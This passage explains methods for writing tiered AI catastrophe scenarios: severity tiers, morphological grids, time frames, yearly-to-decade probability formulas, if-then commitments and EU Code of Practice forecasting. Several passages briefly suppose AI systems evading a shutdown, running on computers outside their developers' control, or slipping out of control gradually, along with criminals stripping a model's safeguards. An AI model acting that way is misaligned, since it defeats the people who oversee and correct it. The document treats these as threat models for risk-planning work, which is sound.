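The example at the start used a different hazard in each tier: a cyberattack, an epidemic and a loss of control. Insurers and civil-protection agencies often grade one hazard at several intensities instead. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, publishes systemic risk scenarios that estimate the economic losses from an event, such as a large cyberattack, at three levels of severity. Switzerland's national risk analysis describes each hazard, such as an earthquake or an electricity shortage, at three intensities.

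For AI, a planner could grade the hospital attack in three tiers. In the mildest, criminals shut down one group of hospitals for a day. In the next, they shut down every hospital in the country for a week, and in the worst, they disable hospitals and power grids in several countries for a month. Comparing the tiers shows which assumptions the harm depends on. For example, if working backups would cut a hospital's outage from a week to a day, they are worth paying for.

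The drawback is that three versions of one attack leave out epidemics. A planner with enough time could grade each important hazard separately using the same cut-offs, so that tier 2 means the same number of deaths whatever the cause. With less time, a planner could still cover several hazards by assigning a different one to each tier.

### How many tiers, and how far apart?

There is no agreed number of tiers. Stix and colleagues use three degrees, and Wisakanto and colleagues use six levels. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that the broad risk categories in AI companies' safety policies hide important differences, which can happen with too few levels. But having too many leads to arguments about borderline cases.

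A cut-off between tiers is of practical use if crossing it would change what someone does. A hospital, a national government and a group of governments have different powers, so it makes sense to start a new tier roughly where each can no longer cope alone. For most emergency plans, this probably means three to five tiers. Assessors who only want to record and compare risks can use more, since they do not have to plan for each one.

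Cut-offs often rise by factors of ten or more because the possible harms range from one death to the death of all eight billion people, a span of almost ten tenfold steps. If each tier instead covered an equal number of deaths, say a billion, the lowest tier would include every war and epidemic in recorded history.

Wide steps also suit rough estimates. The high end of the cybercrime cost estimate above is ten times the low end, and a tier narrower than that range would imply more precision than the estimate has. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands for this reason.

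Disasters of very different sizes can share a tier. Harm Severity Level 5 runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, a range of more than a hundredfold. Writers can limit the problem by giving an estimated range of deaths beside the tier, so readers can tell whether a scenario falls near the bottom or the top.

### Harm that never crosses the line on one day

A threshold for single incidents misses harm that builds up across many small ones. Suppose faulty AI medical advice kills 40 people a week across a country, one patient at a time. Each incident falls far below a threshold of 50 deaths, but 2,080 people die in a year, which is Harm Severity Level 3.

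Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem with cybercrime. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in harm. The inputs are their own illustrative guesses, and the calculation ignores AI's help to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, email fraud and common malware. The yearly total is far above the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, but that threshold applies to a single incident, and most of these crimes would fall far below it.

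The simplest remedy is to state a period and add up the harm within it, for instance "more than 700 deaths from the same cause within a year". Someone then has to decide which deaths share a cause. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* includes a test for whether an incident has the same root cause, technical or otherwise, as earlier ones within a set time window. A short window will miss slow harm, while a long one will eventually push almost any persistent problem over the threshold.

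Gradual loss of control is harder to handle, because there may be no deaths to count until very late. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats it as a separate risk from sudden loss of control. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potential "creeping problem", since people may be unable to say when they lost control, and the world could be on a path to disaster before any damage appears.

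For harm of this kind, planners can track a rate of change. Anterola and colleagues suggest this for AI systems that automate AI research. They would measure AI progress, establish the normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks it, without trying to estimate harm. A planner worried about gradual loss of control could similarly track how many important decisions officials can still reverse without an AI system's help. The scenario would still belong in the tier that matches its eventual harm, but planners would have to act on the trend, because it could be too late to regain control by the time deaths reached the cut-off.

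## How are assumptions chosen and stated?

Two teams can agree on the tiers and still write very different scenarios because they start from different assumptions. A team can make its choices visible by using **morphological analysis**. The team lists the uncertain features of the world that affect the harm, gives each feature a few possible values, and removes combinations whose values contradict each other. It then selects a small set from the rest and writes down what must be true in each scenario.

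### A small grid

This grid covers the attack on hospital networks, with one row for each of four kinds of assumption.

| Kind of assumption | Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do? | Help a skilled hacker; run a whole attack alone |
| Actors | Who can run it? | The developer's customers; criminals with a stolen copy; anyone who downloads it |
| Defences | Can the developer cut an attacker off? | Yes; no |
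| Spread of harm | Do the hospitals share one computer supplier? | Yes; no |

Each combination takes one value from every row, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24. Some are impossible because the developer can't cut off criminals who run a stolen copy on their own computers, or people who have downloaded the model. Each of these two contradictions rules out four combinations, which leaves 16.

A planner might choose a mild and a severe scenario from the 16. In the mild scenario, a skilled hacker misuses a customer account, the developer cuts the hacker off, and the attack reaches only one hospital because each hospital runs its own systems. In the severe scenario, criminals have a stolen copy of the AI that can run whole attacks alone, and they use it to shut down every hospital in the country through the supplier they share.

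Different people can check the four kinds of assumption. A developer can test what its model does, police may know who would want to misuse it, and auditors can inspect the defences. Checking assumptions about how harm spreads takes someone who knows the hospitals, banks or power grids involved, so a team of AI specialists could easily miss these assumptions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) develops scenarios for smart electricity grids and social welfare in which the danger comes from AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) affecting one another. Such scenarios need an assumption about how the agents interact, since tests of each agent alone might not reveal the problem.

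The list of features still depends on what the team knows, which was one of Koessler and Schuett's objections to scenario analysis. Published lists of risks partly remedy this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used one that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 kinds. A team could ask what would have to be true for each of the 24 to cause a catastrophe.

### Too many combinations

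Larger grids quickly become unmanageable. Ten features with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A team that spent one minute on each, without stopping, would need more than 18 years.

Checking values in pairs is much faster than checking every combination. Ten features form 45 pairs, and with five values per feature, each pair of features has 25 pairs of values, so the team has only 1,125 pairs to check. If two values contradict each other, the team can discard all 390,625 combinations that contain both. Practitioners call this step cross-consistency assessment.

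Giving each feature fewer possible values also reduces the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no features give only 1,024, but they leave out detail. For example, a yes-or-no feature for whether a developer can cut off an attacker can't show that doing so would take a week. A team can also drop features that would not change anyone's decision, or group combinations that lead to similar stories.

A team planning against catastrophe should discard a combination of assumptions only if it is contradictory or irrelevant, not because it is unlikely. The team should record the reason each time so that someone can reverse the decision later.

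### Katzke's case for scenario planning

In early 2024, Corin Katzke argued for applying scenario planning to existential risk from AI, which he takes to include human extinction, permanent disempowerment and dystopia. He wrote for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works to reduce this risk.

Katzke argues that nobody forecasts AI reliably. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters often have no similar past events to use as a baseline. In one tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts) debated existential risks for months, yet their estimates for AI did not converge. Katzke therefore wants researchers to test each strategy against several plausible futures. If a strategy works in only some of them, forecasters can concentrate on whether those futures are more likely than the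 others.

Katzke's example is a grid of nine scenarios that combines three possibilities for artificial general intelligence (in about five years, in about twenty, or business as usual) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. He thinks people can reason directly about four to six features at most. Hua and Belfield reached that limit in a study of EU competition law with 486 combinations, so they mostly considered one feature at a time. Katzke objects that considering features separately hides how they interact. For example, someone might generally prefer general intelligence to arrive later, but prefer it sooner if AI safety turned out to be easy.

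Katzke judges a strategy using **threat models**, which describe how an existential catastrophe could happen, and **theories of victory**, which describe how the world could avoid one. A massive cyberattack does not count as a threat model because it would not directly threaten humanity's future. But he points out that smaller disasters can still change existential risk, either by weakening society or by serving as a warning. Writers of tiered scenarios can therefore note beside each lower tier how it would affect the assumptions in the tiers above.

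Katzke wants a theory of victory to be plausible, to guide action, and to be sustainable, meaning that it keeps reducing the risk over time. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe per year gives a chance of about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). One reader objected in the comments that a constant risk would be acceptable if it were low enough, such as one expected catastrophe in many millions of years. Katzke agreed that this could also be sustainable.

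One comment challenged his evidence about forecasting by quoting a tournament participant who had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The failure to converge may therefore reflect who took part more than the limits of forecasting in general. Another comment argued that the best predictors of AI progress mostly work at the leading AI companies, where many details are secret. Both are fair criticisms of his examples, but a planner outside those companies would still lack reliable forecasts.

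In April 2024, Convergence Analysis described AI Clarity, a research programme based on this approach. Its researchers planned to collect existing scenarios, generate new ones by combining features, examine the evidence behind each assumption, and look for strategies that reduce existential risk across all the plausible scenarios. They prioritised scenarios in which AI transforms society within about ten years, because these would leave little time to prepare.

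### Using expert ratings to group scenarios

Katzke also discusses a much larger grid from Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They chose 14 features, such as the speed of AI progress, the degree of international competition and the strength of governance. They count 47 possible values across these features and 15,116,544 combinations, although the numbers of values per feature that they multiply to get this total add up to 46.

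They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and others to rate each value for impact and likelihood. They collected 79 sets of likelihood ratings but only 42 of impact, which respondents found harder to judge. They then paired the values and averaged the ratings. For example, artificial general intelligence scored 0.74 for impact and a competitive transition to advanced AI scored 0.50, so the pair scored about 0.6. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they had 1,120 left. A clustering algorithm sorted these into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers wrote a scenario for each:

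- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward, AI stays weak, and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- **Accelerating Change:** technology companies gain power and AI changes faster than institutions can manage, with advanced AI arriving between 2042 and 2062.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** many simple AI agents, spread across connected networks, become hard to control over the same period.
- **Emergence:** AI improves abruptly during an arms race, before 2042.

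Emergence has the highest impact and the lowest likelihood of the four scenarios, while Balancing Act has the lowest impact. The set is therefore nearly tiered, although it has no cut-offs for harm.

Katzke cautions that these scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. One reader replied that the groups might be more accurate than the individual forecasts, if experts disagree about timing but agree on how one feature affects another. Katzke accepted this in principle, but pointed out that experts would have to agree on 91 relationships, one for each pair of the 14 features.

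The survey could not show whether a scenario's assumed values were likely to occur together, because Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each value independently. They later calculated correlations between the ratings, but two values can receive similar ratings without being likely to occur together. The Emergence scenario, for instance, combines an abrupt leap in AI with an Asian country leading its development, and no respondent had to say whether one would make the other more likely. The likelihood ratings also aren't ordinary probabilities, because those for the three possible arrival periods of advanced AI (42%, 66% and 43%) add up to 151%.

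In an online comment that appears to be about this survey, Kilian called it "rather ambiguous" and said it was his first attempt at one. The study usefully demonstrates how to reduce a huge grid, but it is weak evidence about which assumptions belong together.

### Five scenarios with written assumptions

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes five scenarios that begin in 2025. Each has four baseline assumptions and two possible endings.

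| Scenario | One of its assumptions | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | More computing power brings sharply diminishing returns | Useful, widely available AI; or a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A handful of giant companies dominate | A productive economy of AI agents; or companies that can pressure governments |
| Diplomacy | A widely publicised incident leads countries to cooperate | Global licensing of advanced AI; or a fragile pause |
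| Arms race | No country can verify what the others are building | War over Taiwan; or a standoff between three blocs |
| Take-off | AI systems take over their own development | Abundance under machine-led government; or loss of control |

CFG began with 25 features that could change important policy or investment decisions. It cut them to nine by looking for features that were as causally independent of one another as possible. For example, it excluded public backlash, which it considered a cause of other features, and job losses, which it considered mostly a consequence of AI capability. The remaining nine were yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether a powerful model is available for anyone to download. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers.

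The team then discarded combinations that contained certain pairs or triplets of values. Four rules it describes would together reduce the 512 combinations to 210. One rules out an escalating AI rivalry between the United States and China without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not treat AI as urgent enough without it. This is a political judgement rather than a logical contradiction, and a government could start a race because it wrongly believed that automated research was close.

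Another CFG rule depends on how a narrow lead is defined. It excludes cases in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all competitors while the American lead over China is narrow, unless there is an international safety agreement. CFG's list of features defines a narrow lead as less than one year, but its explanation of the rule defines it as at least one year. Only the first definition conflicts with an American developer being a year ahead of everyone.

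The team grouped what remained into about ten stories and revised them with 20 outside experts. It had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but after some feedback that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, it wrote both endings. CFG did not assign likelihoods or rank the scenarios by severity, so this is not a tiered set. A planner could still build one by estimating the harm in the worse endings and ranking them.

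### Making an assumption testable

People can test an assumption if it names something observable, a level, a date, and the evidence that would settle the matter. The Take-off scenario includes the assumption that AI systems take over their own development. Two readers could look at the same company and disagree about whether this had happened. CFG's account of its method has a better definition, that AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold. With a date, a point of comparison and a source of evidence, the assumption might read:

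> By the end of 2028, AI agents at one or more companies can make the whole research process at least three times as fast as it would be with the same staff and no agents, according to an independent audit.

The audit matters because CFG counts the ability even if a company does not use it, and outsiders could not detect an unused ability just by watching how often new models appear. CFG tracks progress with RE-Bench, a test of seven machine-learning research tasks on which AI systems compete with human experts. But a system could excel at all seven without tripling the speed of the whole process. In the Take-off scenario, AI at one point doubles the pace of work on algorithms, but overall innovation speeds up by a factor of only 1.5 because companies lack the computing power to run more experiments.

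Precise numbers don't help if an assumption already includes the outcome it is supposed to explain. CFG defines sufficient guardrails as those that prevent large-scale misuse, which includes misuse that kills more than a million people. A planner who assumes that guardrails are insufficient in this sense has therefore already assumed the disaster. It would be better to name the defence that fails, for example "the developer does not detect a user who spends a month asking for help with a pathogen". An auditor could test that before anyone was harmed.

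Some details are dangerous to publish. Convergence Analysis worried that its scenario research could reveal faster routes to advanced AI or attract investment in it, and planned to restrict sensitive findings. A team writing about biological attacks could publish a general assumption and share the technical version only with people who need it.

### Finding the assumption that matters most

A planner can find the assumption a scenario depends on most by reversing each assumption in turn, keeping the others fixed, and estimating the harm again. In the severe hospital scenario, if the hospitals did not share a supplier, the criminals would have to attack them one by one, and the harm might fall by a tier. If instead the model could help only skilled hackers, an attack could still disable the same hospitals, but fewer people could carry it out. The first change mainly affects severity and the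 second mainly affects likelihood, so the planner should record the two effects separately.

This test can miss defences that back each other up. If a hospital has both paper records and a spare computer system, losing one may do little damage, but losing both could kill patients. The planner therefore also needs to reverse the assumptions about such defences together.

CFG's Plateau scenario has two endings, which depend on whether a fictional company, FrontierAI, succeeds in training a model with five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. If the attempt fails, investment collapses but people continue to benefit from the AI they have. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, a group removes its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. This harmful ending contradicts two of the scenario's baseline assumptions, that AI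 has hit a hard ceiling and that reliable agents remain out of reach. Writers can avoid this confusion by separately listing the assumptions that hold only until the story splits.

The training run determines which ending occurs, but it isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. The cyberattacks also require the rival to release its model and businesses to ignore warnings about their security. A government with no say over the training run might still be able to help small businesses protect themselves. After finding the assumptions that most affect the harm, a planner should ask which of them someone can change.

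### Assumptions that every scenario shares

Adding assumptions to a scenario makes it less probable. Scenarios that look varied can also all depend on the same assumption, and if that assumption is false, the whole set can be useless.

CFG openly states one such assumption, that there is no business-as-usual scenario. It reports rapid transformation across its scenarios whatever AI capabilities they assume, and even in Plateau, AI changes how people work. Readers who doubt that rapid transformation is inevitable will find no scenario that tests this premise. The United States and China are also the leading AI powers in all five scenarios.

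The scenarios also share the assumption that if powerful models are free to download, someone will misuse them on a large scale, because CFG left out cases without such misuse when it reduced its grid. CFG says it omitted these cases because misuse matters more for policy, not because they are unlikely. But someone who reads only the scenarios could conclude that releasing a powerful model always leads to disaster.

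To find shared assumptions, a planner can put the scenarios in columns and the features in rows, then look for rows where every entry is the same. This won't reveal a feature that nobody thought to list, so the planner also needs critics with different knowledge and opinions. CFG consulted experts from academia, civil society and government, but excluded people with direct industry ties to avoid commercial influence. This probably also left it knowing less about what AI companies were doing. Its researchers also met regularly with other scenario writers in a network founded by Convergence Analysis. Such meetings can expose mistakes, but they can also spread assumptions between organisations' scenarios.

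When a planner finds a shared assumption, the simplest remedy is to write one scenario in which it is false. For CFG's set, this could be a future in which anyone can download a powerful model and defenders use it to fix software faster than criminals can attack it.

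## How can a scenario have a time frame when the date is unknown?

Nobody knows when AI will gain most of the abilities that catastrophe scenarios assume, but writers can still give a scenario a useful time frame. They can state the period in which the events could begin, how long the harm would take to grow, or how soon the events could follow a particular advance in AI. Planners need each for a different purpose.

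### Three kinds of time

The **calendar window** is the period in which the events could begin, such as the ten years from January 2027. It matters most for budgets, because a government has to decide how much to spend this year on a disaster that may not come until year nine. A window of only a few years, which is usual in national risk registers, would exclude many AI scenarios. A window also needs a start date, because "within ten years" in a document from 2023 leaves only about seven years by late 2026.

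The **time from onset to full harm** determines how long people have to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered disease first infects 100 people and infections double every four days. After ten doublings, or 40 days, about 100,000 people have caught it. If doctors recognise the disease only at 1,600 infections, on day 16, 24 days remain. A planner therefore can't rely on a vaccine that takes 100 days to make.

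Writers have to name the event that counts as the onset, which in this example is the first infections. If they counted from the day the attackers first asked an AI model for help, the period could be months longer, and the developer might be able to stop the attack during those months.

**Time from a capability threshold** is counted from when AI gains a certain ability. For example, a scenario could have an epidemic begin within two years of the first model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. This time frame can hold whether the model arrives in 2027 or 2040. Writers should name the starting event precisely, because a company may have such a model for a year before it sells access, and criminals may wait even longer for a version they can download.

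The example scenarios from the start could have all three, again with invented periods:

| Scenario | Calendar window | From onset to full harm | From a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospital networks | Within one year | Days after the first hospital loses its systems | Within six months of criminals obtaining a model that can run a whole attack alone |
| AI-assisted epidemic | Within three years | Months after the first infections | Within two years of a model that can guide a novice |
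| Loss of control | Within ten years | Weeks or years after the systems first evade a shutdown | Within three years of systems that can run on computers their developers do not control |

### From a yearly rate to a chance over ten years

To compare scenarios with different windows, a planner needs a way to convert a yearly rate into a chance over several years. If a catastrophe has a constant rate r per year, the chance of at least one in T years is:

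chance = 1 − exp(−rT)

The formula comes from dividing the T years into n short intervals. Each interval has a chance of about rT/n of containing the catastrophe, so the chance that none does is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT). At 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

| Rate per year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
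|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 22.1% | 39.3% | 77.7% |

Multiplying the annual rate by the number of years is accurate enough when the rate is small and the window is short. It fails for higher rates or longer windows; for example, 5% a year for 30 years would give a probability of 150%.

The formula also works in reverse, as r = −ln(1 − chance) ÷ T. Suppose one scenario has a 1% chance of beginning within a year and another has a 5% chance of beginning within ten years. Their rates are about 1% and 0.5% a year, so the first is more likely to begin over any period of the same length. If a table lists probabilities for different windows side by side, a planner can easily mistake the second for the more likely one.

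If the rate of catastrophe is constant, a quiet decade does not change the risk in the next one, but it is some evidence about what the rate is. Suppose a planner thinks 0.1% and 5% a year are equally likely to be the true rate. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 99% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one. After such a decade, the planner should put the probability of the higher rate at 0.61 ÷ (0.99 + 0.61), or about 38%, down from 50%. Ten quiet years are therefore only modest evidence against even a rate as high as 5%.

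### When the rate changes

A constant rate is rarely a good assumption for AI, because the models and the defences against them keep changing. The planner can account for a changing rate by replacing rT with the sum of the rates for each year.

Suppose the annual rate of catastrophe is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year. Over five years the rates are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%, which add up to 3.1%. The chance of catastrophe over the five years is 1 − exp(−0.031), or about 3%, compared with 0.5% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%. A four-year window would leave out just over half of this risk, because that share falls in the fifth year.

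If the same trend continued for ten years, the chance would reach 64%, compared with 1% at the constant rate. An analyst who knew the current rate exactly could therefore still badly underestimate the risk over the decade. The analyst could also overestimate it if better defences halved the rate every year, because the yearly rates would then never add up to more than 0.2%, however long the window.

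The five-year chance also depends on how the rate rises within each year. The 3% figure assumes that the rate jumps at the start of each year. If it instead climbed smoothly, doubling over each year, the five-year chance would be about 4.4%. Writers who assume a trend should state its starting rate, its shape, and when they expect it to end, because a rate that kept doubling indefinitely would make disaster almost certain.

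### When the dangerous ability does not exist yet

Many scenarios cannot begin until AI can do something it cannot do now. For these, the planner estimates the years of exposure, which are the years of the window that would be left after AI gained the ability.

In this example, the window is ten years, and once the ability exists the rate of catastrophe is 2% a year:

| Arrival of the ability | Probability | Years of exposure | Chance of catastrophe if so | Contribution |
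|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two years | 30% | 8 | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| After six years | 30% | 4 | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| Not within ten years | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Each contribution is the probability of that arrival date multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if the ability arrives then. The contributions add up to about 6.7%. If the ability already existed, the ten-year chance would be 18.1%, so uncertainty about arrival changes the result a lot, but the result can still be calculated.

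As a shortcut, a planner could use the average exposure of 3.6 years. This gives 6.9%, which is slightly too high because each extra year of exposure adds a little less risk than the one before. The error is small at a rate of 2% but grows with the rate.

The calculation also assumes that the rate is the same whenever the ability arrives. This may be wrong, because an early arrival could leave hospitals, laboratories and governments less time to prepare. If the rate were 3% a year after an early arrival and 1% after a late one, the total would rise to about 7.6%, and more than four-fifths of that total would come from the early arrival, so a planner who thinks early arrival is unlikely might still prepare mainly for that case.

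### How far apart the dates are

Published dates for advanced AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

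The 2050 figure is easy to misuse because it assumes that general intelligence arrives this century. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of its arrival by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. The question also concerns when the panel would agree, which could be some time after the AI first existed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for a much faster scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the same group, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, the length would grow tenfold in 13 to 15 months. If it doubled every eight months, the same growth would take about 27 months.

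These figures do not directly contradict the 2050 median, because AI could take over AI research well before it outperformed top professionals in every office job. A system that completes long programming tasks might still be poor at law or management. But the gap also reflects disagreement about how quickly the remaining abilities would follow. Some people expect automated research to speed up further progress, while others expect delays from shortages of data, computing power or real-world experience.

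AI progress is hard to forecast even one year ahead. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of a contest in which 413 entrants predicted AI progress in 2025. Scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, rose faster than the entrants' combined forecast. On RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research that CFG also uses, two of AI Futures Project's own forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, although both finished in the top 41. The entrants chose to take part, so they may not represent forecasters in general. Still, the results are a reason to estimate a separate date for each dangerous ability, because hacking skills may improve much faster than a general forecast would suggest.

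Many scenarios also don't depend on when general intelligence arrives. The attack on hospital networks requires only a model that can break into networks without human help, and two models had completed a simulated attack of this kind by April 2026. A planner who waited for general intelligence before preparing for that attack would probably start too late.

For scenarios that depend on a distant ability, a disagreement about dates can change the estimated chance of catastrophe by a factor of several. In the ten-year example, someone certain that the ability would arrive after two years would estimate a 14.8% chance. Someone who gave a 10% chance to arrival after two years, 20% to arrival after six, and 70% to no arrival within the window would estimate only 3.0%. But both would agree that the chance of catastrophe in the first four years after arrival was 7.7%. They could therefore write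 the same scenario and the same response, and disagree only about how soon to fund it.

### Replacing dates with thresholds

If-then commitments are promises that AI companies tie to capability thresholds instead of dates. For example, a company can promise to have stronger security in place if its models can help someone make a biological weapon, without predicting when that will happen. If progress is fast, the promise takes effect sooner. If progress is slow, the company avoids spending money on safeguards before it needs them.

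The promise only works if the company can meet it in time. Suppose new safeguards take eight months to install, and the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. If the danger begins with tasks that would take a person 32 hours, the company has to start work two doublings earlier, when its models can complete 8-hour tasks. If it tests its models only every two months, it could also learn up to two months late that they have reached that level. To allow for the full ten months, it would have to set its warning level at about 5.7 hours.

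This calculation depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress. If the doubling time fell to three months, the warning level would have to fall to about 3.2 hours. So with an if-then commitment, the company doesn't have to predict exactly when a dangerous ability will arrive, but it still has to predict how much notice it will get.

People can also disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic could not confidently apply its own wording on biological weapons to Claude Opus 4.7, as described above. A company usually makes the first judgement about its own model, and it may lose customers or delay a release if it decides that the model has reached the threshold. Testers can miss an ability because they did not try the right tools or instructions, or overestimate one because the test is easier than the real task.

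Experts do not agree on how to design thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked participants how far they agreed with 98 statements. Most wanted several groups to take part in setting thresholds and wanted different types of threshold for different purposes. They were divided over how to set each type, how many thresholds there should be, and what role the computing power used in training should play. Computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, but it only roughly predicts what the model will be able to do.

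When a threshold is disputed, a company can assume a model has crossed it unless tests rule this out. Some harmless models will then trigger expensive safeguards. That is often acceptable when missing a dangerous model could kill many people, but a company that has too many false alarms will be tempted to weaken the rule.

### How quickly one company moved between levels

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how little time can separate two risk thresholds. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated that model as "High" for cyber risk as a precaution, and it was the first model the company launched at that level, on 5 February. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the next level up. OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" classification on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began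 releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

The move from "High" to "Critical" took about seven months. If OpenAI had started building a safeguard only when a model first reached "High", and the work took a year, the safeguard would have arrived about five months late. The public had only 25 days' warning, from OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out "Critical" to the confirmation.

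The seven-month interval is a weak basis for predicting the next one. It comes from one company and one type of risk, and nothing suggests that OpenAI spaced its levels evenly. The precautionary "High" rating may have come before a model fully met the definition, which would make the interval look longer. The announcement dates also lag behind the abilities, since Astra existed before OpenAI classified it. Planners should prepare the safeguards for the next level while models are still at the current one.

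### What the EU asks companies to forecast

European rules combine thresholds with estimated dates. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to companies whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and, together with the AI Board of national representatives, confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that sign the code must still obey the Act, and following the code does not conclusively prove that they have.

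Each signatory must write a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) states that the framework must include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the signatory has not yet reached. Signatories can define the tiers by what a model can do, how it tends to behave, an estimate of the risk, or another measure. They must also leave a safety margin for abilities that testers missed or that emerge after testing, and for safeguards that people get around.

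Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when one of their models is likely to pass "the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by their existing models. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other companies. They must justify the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties", and outline the safeguards they would need at each tier.

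For example, a company might estimate a 20% chance of reaching its next cyber tier by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. It might add that the estimate assumes a new data centre opens on schedule and a particular test reliably measures hacking ability. If the data centre opened six months late, an official could ask for a new estimate. The official could also compare the dates with the time the company needs to install the safeguards for that tier.

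Measure 1.1 does not limit the width of a date range or require a probability for it, so a company could answer "between 2027 and 2035" without explaining how likely the early years are. This would be little help to anyone deciding when to act. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a sample framework based mainly on the code, with a section for estimated timelines for reaching higher tiers. METR released it as a template for companies to adapt and cautioned that it was not necessarily the framework METR considered best.

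The tiers usually concern what a model can do, so an estimated date for reaching one is not a date for a disaster. A company could have the model for months before anyone outside could use or steal it. The code separately requires risk scenarios for every systemic risk a company identifies, but Measure 2.2, which covers them, leaves their number and level of detail to the company and does not mention time frames. A planner could connect the two requirements by starting a scenario at the estimated date, then adding an estimate of how long misuse would take to follow.

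Another problem is that a company may have already reached its top tier. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work fits the code. OpenAI's cyber scale has only two levels, "High" and "Critical", and Astra has since reached "Critical". To meet the requirement for a tier not yet reached, OpenAI would apparently have to add a higher level or divide "Critical" into several.

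### Keeping the estimates up to date

Signatories must finalise their framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that they have a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. They must then give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. These records let officials see whether a company keeps moving its estimates earlier or later, which would suggest a consistent error. Outsiders may see only a summary, which companies publish when it is needed to reduce risks.

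A company must reassess its framework every 12 months after putting the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, or a model likely to gain materially different abilities. The reassessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months.

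OpenAI moved from "High" to "Critical" in less than 12 months, so the annual review alone could miss a whole tier. The provision for earlier reviews should catch such a change, but only if the company notices it. A more cautious company could review its estimate at intervals of half the shortest time it thinks it might take to reach the next tier, or every three months if that time were six months.

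The obligations began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It is too early to tell whether companies will produce usable estimates.

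### Combining forecasts from several companies

An estimate from one company covers only its own models, and a dangerous ability may first appear elsewhere. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the code's signatories considered combining the companies' estimates into an overall view of the industry. They discussed this in March 2026 at the third meeting of their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

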